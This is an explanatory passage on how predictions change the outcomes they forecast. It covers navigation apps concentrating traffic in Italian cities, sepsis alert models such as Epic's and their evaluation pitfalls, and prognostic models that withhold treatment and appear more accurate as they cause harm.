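Cornacchia and colleagues simulated the busiest hour of the morning in three Italian cities to study what happens as more drivers follow a navigation app. They used SUMO, an open-source program that models individual vehicles, junctions and queues. GPS records from private cars showed where trips began and ended. For each trip, the researchers requested routes from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and three TomTom settings. They raised the share of drivers following the recommended routes from none to all in steps of ten percentage points, and ran each simulation ten times with different drivers following the app.

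Route diversity, measured as the number of road segments that at least one vehicle used, rose by about 1% at most when adoption of navigation apps was low. It fell once adoption passed a threshold of roughly 25% to 50%, depending on the city and service. In heavy traffic, emissions per vehicle fell at first as adoption rose, but further adoption often reduced the benefit.

| City | Fall in route diversity at full adoption | Share of emissions on major roads, from no adoption to full adoption | Emissions in heavy traffic |
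|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | from 18% to 36% | lowest at 70–80% adoption |
| Milan | 4–7% | from 10% to 26% | 19–22% lower at full adoption with Google and TomTom; lowest at 60–70% adoption with Mapbox and Bing |
| Rome | 10–14% | from 26% to 34% | lowest at 20–70% adoption; four of the six services raised emissions at high adoption |

The largest increase in Rome was 9.1%, with Bing Maps, compared with the simulation in which nobody followed an app. The results may differ between the cities because the recommended routes in Rome added cars to major roads that were already busy, while those in Milan used major roads that had been fairly quiet. TomTom's fuel-saving routes followed much the same pattern as the others, because a route that saves fuel for one driver may stop doing so when thousands take it.

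The researchers also simulated a grid of identical roads to check that the results didn't depend on the layout of these cities. When all the cars had the same starting point and destination, emissions kept falling even though the routes became less varied. When they added a second stream of cars that crossed the first, emissions fell and then levelled off, because the fastest routes met at the same junctions. Less varied routes are therefore a problem for emissions only when they bring too many cars to the same junctions.

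How far these results apply to real cities depends partly on how the simulation models drivers who don't follow an app. For each of these drivers, the software multiplied the travel time of every road segment by a random number between 1 and 5, then chose the route with the lowest adjusted travel time. Two drivers making the same trip could therefore take very different routes. This assumption accounts for some of the fall in route diversity, because replacing these routes with recommended ones removes variety that the random numbers created.

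The results were similar when the upper limit was 3 or 7, but all three versions assume that drivers vary at random. Real commuters may all know the same main road. Comparing the simulated routes with GPS records would show whether the routes of drivers without an app are as varied as the simulated ones. The trip data are also sparse in some places. For Rome, where the apps did the most harm, they cover 13,647 trips by 1,965 vehicles.

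Another weakness is that Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the services used typical traffic instead of live conditions. This kept accidents and roadworks out of the simulation, but it also meant that the services couldn't send some drivers elsewhere when a recommended road filled up and slowed down, as an app with live data would. In effect, the researchers increased the number of people following a forecast without updating the forecast. Cabannes (2022) concludes in the thesis *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* that routing with live information spread congestion through the network.

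Cornacchia and colleagues argue instead that feedback between apps and drivers would probably make the concentration worse, so that their results underestimate it. This could happen if apps sent large groups of drivers back and forth, as in the example of the two bridges. The simulations cannot show which view is right, because they contain no feedback. Researchers have the tools to add it. *Simulating the Impact of Dynamic Rerouting on Metropolitan-Scale Traffic Systems* (2022) describes a model of the San Francisco Bay Area with 19 million trips a day, in which half of the drivers can change route on the way.

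The evidence that similar requests produce similar routes is firmer, because the routes came from the services themselves. On average, routes from different services overlapped by about 76%. Competition between apps is therefore unlikely to spread traffic much, just as competing AI assistants might still give many people the same advice. According to Cornacchia and colleagues, offering each driver up to three alternatives would help only slightly, because the alternatives often share the same efficient roads.

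### Whether drivers learn from traffic information

Unlike real drivers, the simulated drivers never learned from a bad journey. *Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026) tested the effect of such learning in a laboratory experiment with 48 groups of six people, 36 in China and 12 in the United States.

In every round, each person chose between two routes without knowing what the others had chosen. Each person on the wide route lost one point for every person on it, and each person on the narrow route lost two points for every person on it. If two people took the wide route and four took the narrow one, for example, those on the wide route lost 2 points each and those on the narrow route lost 8. Each person also earned a random amount between 6 and 16 points for arriving, and received real money for their points.

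The group does best when four people take the wide route and two take the narrow one, so that everybody loses 4 points. Nobody could then do better by switching. Unlike in the 60-minute road example, the user equilibrium is also the system optimum, so an average loss above 4 points means that the group failed to coordinate.

Each group played 40 rounds under each of three conditions, in varying order. After each round, nobody, half the group or everybody learned how many people had taken each route. Those without this information saw only their own earnings. Because the payment for arriving was random, they could not work out exactly how crowded their route had been.

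Noussair and Qiao's *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) give the average costs in points. The figures below cover only the first two conditions each group played, because practice had clearly reduced costs for groups that played without information last.

| Who learned the traffic counts | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 31–40 | All 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.58 |
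| Half of the group | 4.57 | 4.44 | 4.52 |
| Everybody | 4.72 | 4.34 | 4.51 |

Compared with informing nobody, informing everybody raised the average cost by 2.6% in the first ten rounds but lowered it by almost 5% in the last ten. Both differences were statistically significant, but over all 40 rounds they nearly cancelled out, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

Computer models of the game suggest an explanation for the early loss. After a round when the wide route was too crowded, all the informed drivers have a reason to switch to the narrow one, and if too many switch, they crowd that route instead. The data fit this explanation. When everybody had the information, the number of people on the wide route at first varied slightly more from round to round than when nobody had it, but less by the end.

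Among groups playing their first condition, those with full information became much better at repeating the ideal split. In the last ten rounds, they achieved it twice in a row 38% of the time, compared with 11% for groups without information.

The experiment is good evidence that the effect of traffic information can change direction as people gain experience. If Noussair and Qiao had stopped after ten rounds, they would have found only the harm. Its numbers are weaker evidence about city traffic. The same six people chose between two unchanging routes, whereas drivers in a city face a different crowd every day, as well as accidents and roadworks, and may never settle into a stable pattern. The participants also had to draw their own conclusions from past traffic counts, while an app's users can follow its advice without learning anything about the traffic.

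### Costs moved onto residents

Average travel time doesn't measure the noise, pollution and danger that traffic brings to people who live beside the road. *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation* (2021) notes that most route guidance looks for the quickest route, which can take drivers off a highway and onto local streets to save a few minutes. A report by the City of Bellevue, in Washington State, describes apps directing drivers past schools and parks that planners had deliberately placed away from main roads. In the Italian simulations, the extra traffic fell mainly on people living near highways and other major roads.

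In January 2018, Leonia, New Jersey, a borough about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge into New York City, banned non-residents from most of its streets during rush hours unless they had business there. According to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018), the police chief, who had only 18 officers to deal with the traffic, blamed Waze and other navigation apps, which had been sending thousands of cars a day through the borough.

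Drivers who broke the rule risked a $200 penalty or up to 15 days in jail. Local businesses soon complained that the ban was losing them customers, and the borough changed the wording of its signs, as WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Will Make Road Closure Warnings 'Less Foreboding'* (2018) describes. Jacqueline Rosa sued the borough, and the state's Department of Transportation joined the case.

In August 2018, in *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*, Judge Bariso (2018) declared the ban void because it affected a state road and Leonia had not obtained the state's approval. CBS News reported that the borough also had to notify Waze and other app companies, because the apps, which Leonia had blamed for the traffic, were showing the streets as off-limits to outsiders.

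Leonia passed revised rules, but the state's transportation commissioner rejected them in 2020. She accepted that traffic in Leonia was complicated at peak hours, but found from the state's traffic counts that drivers leaving the highways to cut through to the bridge were not the cause. The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey upheld her decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022).

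This finding casts doubt on the usual account that navigation apps filled Leonia with cars. The borough had relied heavily on a traffic study from 1998, before people had navigation apps on their phones, and drivers had used the borough as a shortcut for decades. But the finding does not prove that the apps had no effect. The court gave weight to the commissioner's expertise and did not analyse the traffic itself. To measure how much traffic the apps added, the borough would have needed counts from before the apps became popular, and similar counts from a town where they did not recommend a shortcut.

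## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024). Patients need antibiotics quickly, often with fluids through a vein to support their blood pressure. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality.

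Doctors and nurses can miss the early stages of sepsis because a fast pulse, a fever or confusion can have many other causes. Many hospitals therefore use software that checks patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. If an alert leads staff to prevent the illness it warned of, it is a self-defeating prediction.

### What goes into an alert and who receives it

In *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, Mahyoub, Yadav and colleagues (2023) describe a model that Virtua Health built for its five hospitals in New Jersey. They started with about 86 facts about each patient, including age, temperature, blood pressure, laboratory results, long-term illnesses, the number of tubes in their body and the drugs they had received. The model calculates a score every hour. If the score is above a threshold, an alert appears in the patient's record, and clinicians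 can follow the recommended steps or dismiss the alert.

Those steps usually begin with examining the patient. Staff may then measure lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when organs are short of oxygen, and order a blood culture, which tests for bacteria. They may also start fluids and antibiotics before the results arrive.

*From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical nurse who receives a sepsis alert at 2 a.m. for a patient who has no fever and seems well. It is one of three such alerts on that shift. If the alert is correct and the nurse ignores it, the patient could die. Acting on a false alert takes up nursing time, exposes the patient to unnecessary antibiotics and makes staff less likely to trust the next alert.

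Hospital patients usually don't see their sepsis scores, so an alert can change the outcome only if a clinician does something they would otherwise have done later or not at all. The clinician can also examine the patient and may know things missing from the record. The same score can therefore have a large effect on one ward and none on another. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of sepsis alerts in 2023.

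One patient's alert has little effect on other patients, although a busy nurse who answers a false alarm has less time for everyone else.

### When successful treatment looks like a bad prediction

Suppose a model flags 200 patients and gives each a 40% risk of septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Suppose also that 40% is correct for patients who receive only the usual care. Without alerts, 80 of the 200 would go into shock.

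With alerts, staff give early treatment to 75% of these patients, or 150 people, which halves their risk to 20%. Thirty of them go into shock, as do 20 of the 50 patients who are not treated early. The total is 50 instead of 80, so the alerts save 30 people from shock. But the model predicted a risk of 40% for the whole group, and the records will show that only 25% went into shock.

The AUC also falls, as it did in the earlier five-patient example. Suppose the hospital has another 800 patients. The model correctly gives each of them a 5% risk, and none receives early treatment.

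| | Staff cannot see the scores | Staff act on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Shock among the 200 flagged patients | 80 | 50 |
| Shock among the 800 other patients | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flagged patients who go into shock | 40% | 25% |
| Share of shock cases that the model flagged | 67% | 56% |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.70 |

If staff treated all 200 flagged patients and the treatment always worked, only patients the model had not flagged would go into shock. The AUC would then be 0.40, which is worse than guessing.

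Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, say a model can be a "victim of its own success" because the models that lead to the most effective treatment may look the least accurate. They add that clinicians may stop trusting a model that is helping their patients. They suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's recommendations. If staff rarely act on the alerts, successful treatment can't explain much of a fall in accuracy.

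Someone could use the same argument to defend a bad model. If the true risk had been 25% and the treatment did nothing, 50 of the 200 patients would also have gone into shock. In the example, comparing treated and untreated flagged patients would distinguish the two explanations, because 20% of the treated patients and 40% of the untreated ones went into shock. In a real hospital, clinicians tend to treat the sickest patients first, so treated patients can do worse than untreated ones even when the treatment helps. To tell a successful model from a bad one, the hospital needs a sound estimate of what would have happened without the alerts.

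Many studies don't report calibration, the measure that would show the problem most directly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies of sepsis models that update their scores as new data arrive. The studies reported calibration infrequently and inconsistently, and most used past records.

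### When a model picks up clinicians' suspicions

A sepsis model can also look more accurate than it is. Clinicians often suspect sepsis and start treating it before the patient meets the formal criteria. If the model's inputs include those treatments, it can give a patient a high score because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics. Researchers call this label leakage.

The best-known case is the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics.

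In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations. Its AUC was 0.63, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. Abdelqader and colleagues write that the model produced alerts in 18% of all hospitalisations and still missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

Kamran and colleagues then examined how much of the model's apparent skill came from clinicians. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture before the patient met the sepsis criteria. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, leaving out more of the later scores each time. They counted a patient as flagged if the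 score reached 6, the hospital's threshold for an alert.

| Scores included | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, the model was no better than chance. About 5% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, roughly the same share as among all patients.

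Part of this fall occurs because predictions made earlier in a stay draw on less information, which is separate from leakage. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the sepsis criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders from clinicians. When they left out scores from after the first sign of treatment, its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for the Epic model, so the lack of early information may account for more than half of the Epic model's fall. Reliance on clinicians' actions probably explains much of the rest.

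The researchers' method may also exaggerate the contrast between 0.87 and 0.47. They ranked patients by their highest score in the period studied. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 11 days and the others for less than four, so over a whole stay the patients with sepsis had more chances to get a high score. When the researchers counted only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, the patients with sepsis had fewer chances, because half of them met the criteria within five hours. This may be why the lowest AUC is slightly worse than chance.

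Successful treatment could also have lowered the AUC, because the hospital was using the model's scores to generate alerts. Kamran and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. The 2021 test excluded hospitalisations in which an alert could have influenced staff, and its AUC was almost the same as their 0.62.

An alert about a patient whom doctors are already treating for sepsis is unlikely to change the patient's care. A model that mostly produces such alerts could keep a high AUC for years after deployment without helping anyone.

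### The updated Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can adjust it using their own past records. By August 2025, health care organisations with 731 hospitals between them were using it, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

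Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, using data from just after each one began using it. To compare the sites fairly, they set each site's threshold so that the model flagged 60% of sepsis cases. They repeated the test using only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis criteria | AUC before signs of clinicians' suspicion | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis | Median warning before signs of suspicion |
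|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 3.4 hours |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% | 3.2 hours |

Leaving out the later scores barely lowers the AUC, so the new version seems to depend much less on clinicians' suspicions. It also did better at every site than the first version, which ran in the background on the same patients and had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84.

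The warning times apply only to patients whom the model correctly flagged, and most flagged patients did not develop sepsis. There are even more false alarms if each score counts separately, and staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 high scores to find one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. The test also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using their scores. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

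The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of cases also differed widely. It was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

Alerts can also affect which patients are counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require signs of organ damage and a suspected infection. Their computer search of the records counted an infection as suspected if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert can prompt both steps. Suppose a patient's kidneys are failing because of dehydration, and an alert leads a cautious doctor to order a culture and two doses of antibiotics. The records will then show a case of sepsis that the model predicted correctly. If the doctor had ignored the alert, it would have counted as a false alarm.

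The alert has then helped to create the diagnosis that confirms it, so the prediction is self-fulfilling even though the patient's illness has not changed. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may have inflated the model's accuracy. They think it was probably small, because each site had already used alerts from the first version and the overall rate of sepsis did not change.

The steady rate is only partly reassuring, because alerts could prevent some cases while adding a similar number of doubtful ones, or shift the diagnosis from some patients to others. The comparison between the two versions may also favour the new one, because staff saw only its alerts. Patients it flagged were therefore more likely to get the cultures and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis than patients flagged only by the old version. Hiding both versions' alerts from staff would have avoided this,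 but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

The time when a patient meets the Sepsis-3 criteria is also a late point from which to measure how early a warning comes. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the criteria. By comparison, the model's median warning at three of the four sites in Wong and colleagues' test came 1.9, 4.2 and 7.3 hours before patients met the criteria.

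### A hospital model whose accuracy did not change

Virtua's model performed about as well in use as it had on past records. Mahyoub and colleagues trained it on 70% of 17,750 hospitalisations and tested it on the rest, where it flagged 92% of patients with sepsis and 7% of patients without it. Over three weeks of live use in all five hospitals, it flagged 91% and 6%.

Mahyoub and colleagues identified sepsis from the diagnosis codes on patients' records. A patient who avoids shock because of early antibiotics still leaves hospital with a sepsis code, so the alerts could have prevented many deaths without changing the model's measured accuracy. In the example of the 200 patients, successful treatment would make the model look worse because the outcome was shock, which treatment can prevent.

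The results don't rule out feedback either. Mahyoub and colleagues warn that hourly alerts may have changed how clinicians treated patients and made the model look more accurate. The model's inputs also included counts of several antibiotics, so it may partly reflect what clinicians already suspect. If it does, its accuracy could stay the same whether or not the alerts help.

The live test could also have missed a real change in accuracy, partly because it was small, with 98 septic patients among 1,896. The model flagged about 89 of the 98, which is compatible with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. The researchers identified sepsis differently too, using diagnosis codes in the test on past records and billing categories in the live test.

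The alerts had probably become less reliable, even though the two headline figures had barely changed. Sepsis was present in 13% of the past cases used for testing but only 5% of patients in the live period. In the earlier test, 63% of flagged patients had sepsis. The live figures imply about 89 correct flags and 108 false ones, so only about 45% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Unchanged calibration would be no more reassuring, because it can mean that acting on the scores made no difference to patients. Researchers have to measure patient outcomes to find out whether an alert helps.

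### Whether alerts reduce deaths

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, is a machine-learning model whose alerts prompt clinicians to record whether they think the patient has sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, it issued 31,591 alerts across 469,419 hospital visits. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

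A 2022 study of TREWS by Adams, Henry and colleagues covered 6,877 patients with sepsis. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, after adjustment for differences between the patients, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others. This is a relative reduction of 18.7%, which implies mortality of about 14.3% in the first group and 17.6% in the second.

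Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the comparison measures the benefit of a quick response, not of the alert itself. Clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly, and they may have been faster when a patient had a typical and treatable form of sepsis, or when the ward was quiet and all its patients were getting better care. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that appear in the records.

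The University of California San Diego tested another model, COMPOSER, by comparing periods before and after its introduction. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) covers 6,217 adults with sepsis in two emergency departments between January 2021 and April 2023. After COMPOSER began alerting nurses, hospital mortality among these patients was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected from the earlier data, a relative fall of 17%. The share who received the full set of recommended treatments was 5 points higher.

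Other changes over those years could have contributed. The earlier period included major waves of COVID-19, and hospitals that introduce a sepsis alert often train staff and revise procedures at the same time. The alert may also have changed which patients counted as having sepsis. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with sepsis and 10 die. If alerts lead staff to diagnose sepsis in another 10 patients who are mildly ill and all survive, mortality falls from 10% to 9.1% even though the same number of people die.

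*Digital innovation in healthcare* (2025) shows how much a before-and-after result can depend on existing trends. It used the records of 718,000 patients from four groups of hospitals in Britain's National Health Service between 2010 and 2020. At first, the odds of dying within 30 days appeared to be 5% to 12% lower after the hospitals introduced their new systems. Once the researchers accounted for how mortality had already been changing, they found a significant reduction in only two of the three groups that had introduced a sepsis screening tool.

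#### The SCREEN trial

The largest randomised test is the SCREEN trial by Arabi and colleagues, published in *JAMA*. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* gives its results in detail. The trial began in October 2019 on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. At first, the software ran silently on every ward. The researchers then switched on the alerts for five wards at a time, in random order, until every ward had them, a design called a stepped-wedge trial. The analysis counted deaths among all admitted patients, so extra diagnoses of mild sepsis could not lower the death rate.

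The alert in SCREEN used the quick Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (qSOFA), not a machine-learning model. qSOFA is a simple score based on three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. If a patient had at least two of them within 12 hours, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor. NEJM Journal Watch notes that staff had training in how to respond.

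The raw death rates were almost the same. Of 29,442 patients admitted to wards with visible alerts, 937 (3.2%) died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 961 of 30,613 (3.1%) on wards with silent alerts. After adjusting for differences between wards and changes over time, the researchers estimated that the alerts reduced the risk of death by 15% (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). This would mean one death avoided for about every 206 patients screened.

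Equal raw rates can hide a benefit because most patients with visible alerts arrived later in the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. On wards with visible alerts, 11.8% of patients had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% on the other wards. The invented figures below show how a benefit could be hidden in this way.

| | Deaths with silent alerts | Deaths with visible alerts |
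|---|---|---|
| Early months | 84 of 3,000 (2.8%) | 24 of 1,000 (2.4%) |
| Later months | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) | 97 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Whole trial | 122 of 4,000 (3.1%) | 121 of 4,000 (3.0%) |

In each period, mortality is about 15% lower with visible alerts, but overall mortality is nearly equal with and without them because most patients with visible alerts arrived in the more dangerous months. SCREEN's result therefore depends on how well the statistical model accounted for the pandemic. The adjustment was planned in advance, which makes it more credible, but the pandemic also disrupted the trial by turning some wards into intensive care units.

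The alerts changed care. Among patients who triggered one, 14.4% received fluids within 12 hours when staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% when they could not. The share who had blood cultures rose from 50% to 60%, and the share given new antibiotics rose from 72% to 81%. Under Sepsis-3, cultures and antibiotics count as evidence of infection, so these figures support the concern that alerts can produce some of the diagnoses used to check them.

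Some results suggest harm. After adjustment, patients on wards with visible alerts had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for cardiac or respiratory arrest and 20% higher odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment. They also had 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic use. But they needed fewer drugs to raise their blood pressure and had fewer new findings of drug-resistant bacteria. Some of the apparent harm may come from COVID-19, which can damage the kidneys, if the adjustment didn't fully remove its effects. The estimate for deaths would then be less reliable too.

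#### A trial of a machine-learning alert

A smaller trial in Thailand did test a machine-learning alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes it as a cluster-randomised trial at a single hospital. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of reaching the emergency department, compared with about 60% under standard care. By three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points.

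This is better evidence than the San Diego comparison that a learned model can speed up treatment, because the groups were treated during the same period. But the figures cover only patients who had sepsis. A hospital deciding whether to use the alert would also need to know how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics because of it.

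## Predictions used to withhold treatment

When a prediction suggests that a patient is unlikely to survive, doctors may withhold a treatment because it is scarce, has serious side effects or seems futile. If the treatment would have helped, withholding it makes death more likely, and the poor prognosis is self-fulfilling.

### A model that gets better as patients die

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. Experts have advised the centre to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will live for six months, and treats only the patients with the best prospects.

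A centre that withholds radiotherapy from patients who are predicted to die sooner will withhold it from those with fast-growing tumours, because these tumours kill sooner. But they also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating patients who were benefiting from it.

The invented figures below show what happens to the model's accuracy. The centre has 1,000 patients, half with each kind of tumour.

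| | Centre treats everyone | Centre treats only slow-growing tumours |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survivors, slow-growing tumours | 300 of 500 (60%) | 300 of 500 (60%) |
| Six-month survivors, fast-growing tumours | 200 of 500 (40%) | 100 of 500 (20%) |
| Deaths | 500 | 600 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The AUC is again calculated by pairing each survivor with each patient who died, with a tied score counting as half a correct ranking. When the centre treats everyone, there are 500 × 500 = 250,000 pairs. In 300 × 300 = 90,000 of them, the survivor had a slow-growing tumour and the other patient a fast-growing one, so the model ranked them correctly. In another 120,000, both patients had the same kind of tumour and so the same score. After the change, there are 400 survivors and 600 deaths, which makes 240,000 pairs. The model ranks 120,000 of these correctly, and 100,000 are ties.

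$$AUC_{\text{before}} = \frac{90{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}(120{,}000)}{250{,}000} = 0.60 \qquad AUC_{\text{after}} = \frac{120{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2}(100{,}000)}{240{,}000} \approx 0.71$$

The new policy causes 100 more deaths, but a centre that monitored only the AUC would conclude that its model had improved. Checking calibration would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the centre might then lower the prediction to 20%, which would fix the calibration without helping any patients.

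### When a higher AUC means harm

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model and its treatment cut-off self-fulfilling if the model's AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. This definition concerns how well the model ranks all the patients, not whether one person's prediction made its own outcome more likely. They call a model harmful if some group of patients has worse average outcomes than under the earlier treatment policy.

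The main results assume that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact, such as whether a tumour grows fast, to divide patients into two groups. They also assume that doctors treated either everyone or no one before the model was deployed and treat only one group afterwards, and that each group's share of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises when the difference in outcomes between the groups widens, which can be good or bad depending on which group's treatment changed.

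| Whom doctors treat after deployment | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy centre belongs in the top row because it used to treat everyone and now withholds treatment from the group with the worse prognosis. The gap can therefore widen only if that group does worse. The bottom row is like a successful sepsis alert, which lowers the AUC by preventing illness in the patients the model ranked highest.

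Suppose also that treatment never lowers either group's chance of survival, and that some patients in each group survive and others die. A policy of treating only the patients with the better prognosis then never lowers the AUC, however well or badly the model ranked patients on past records. High accuracy before deployment therefore does not guarantee that the policy will help.

The researchers calculated the results for a large set of invented hospitals to see whether the problem arises only under extreme conditions. In a preprint with the same title, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) list the values they used, which give 4,840 combinations. The treatment multiplied the odds of the outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by between 0.4 and 2.5, and its effect could differ between the two groups. They dropped combinations in which both groups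 started with the same risk. Their main results also leave out treatments that don't help on average, since regulators would be unlikely to approve those.

The calculations agreed with the table. In some harmful cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1, about as much as in the radiotherapy figures. Harm also occurred when the treatment's effect was similar in both groups. But the calculations use the same assumptions as the proofs and no patient data, so they cannot show how often hospitals deploy models that cause this harm.

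### Calibrated before and after

A second theorem covers a model that is calibrated on past records and that doctors then use to decide whom to treat. The model stays calibrated only if, for each group, the treatment is the same as before or does not affect the outcome.

To be well calibrated both before and after deployment, the model in the radiotherapy example would have to be right each time that 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive. The centre stopped treating those patients after deployment, so their survival can stay at 40% only if radiotherapy never affected it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated in both periods is not useful for treatment decisions.

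That conclusion is too strong if the purpose is to spare patients a useless treatment. Suppose radiotherapy does not improve survival for people with slow-growing tumours, and the centre withholds it from them instead. Survival stays at 60% and 40%, the model remains calibrated, and 500 people avoid the side effects. The theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts, which here is survival, not side effects.

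### When the assumptions fail

Most real scores have more than two levels, and with even three levels the table can give the wrong answer. Suppose a model predicts 60% survival for 20 patients, 50% for 100 others and 40% for another 100, and these predictions are correct when everyone is treated. The hospital then withholds treatment from the two lower groups. Survival falls to 20% in the middle group and doesn't change in the lowest group. Thirty more people die, and the AUC falls from 0.57 to 0.46 because the middle group now has lower survival than the group ranked below it. According to the top row of the table, a fall in AUC would mean the policy had helped.

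Doctors also rarely treat everyone or no one. Suppose the radiotherapy centre used to treat half of each group, and treatment adds 20 percentage points to any patient's chance of survival. Under the new policy, survival rises from 50% to 60% in the slow-growing group and falls from 30% to 20% in the fast-growing group. The AUC rises although the total number of survivors stays the same. The AUC would also rise if the treatment worked slightly better in either group, so a higher AUC does not show whether the policy increases or reduces the number of survivors.

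A change in the mix of patients can change the AUC even if care stays the same. If the share of patients with fast-growing tumours rose from 50% to 80% and the centre continued to treat everyone, the AUC would fall from 0.60 to 0.56.

The calibration theorem generalises better. If a model is calibrated before and after deployment, average survival at each level of its score stays the same, however many levels there are, because it equals the prediction both times. But the average can hide opposite changes. Among patients with a predicted survival of 40%, survival could fall to 20% for half because they needed the withheld treatment, and rise to 60% for the other half because its side effects had been killing them.

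Patients can also change in ways the model doesn't record. Suppose that, because of earlier diagnosis, 60% of people with fast-growing tumours would now survive with radiotherapy and 40% without it. If the centre withholds the treatment, 40% survive, as the model predicted, and 100 more of the 500 patients die than would have with radiotherapy. The model would look calibrated before and after deployment, even though using it did serious harm.

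### Retraining on the deaths of excluded patients

Balcarcel and colleagues follow a hypothetical policy through a second round of training. In their example, a hospital offers ECMO only to patients whose predicted chance of survival is at least 10%. ECMO uses a machine outside the body to add oxygen to a patient's blood. The hospital limits it because it takes a lot of staff and equipment and often causes complications.

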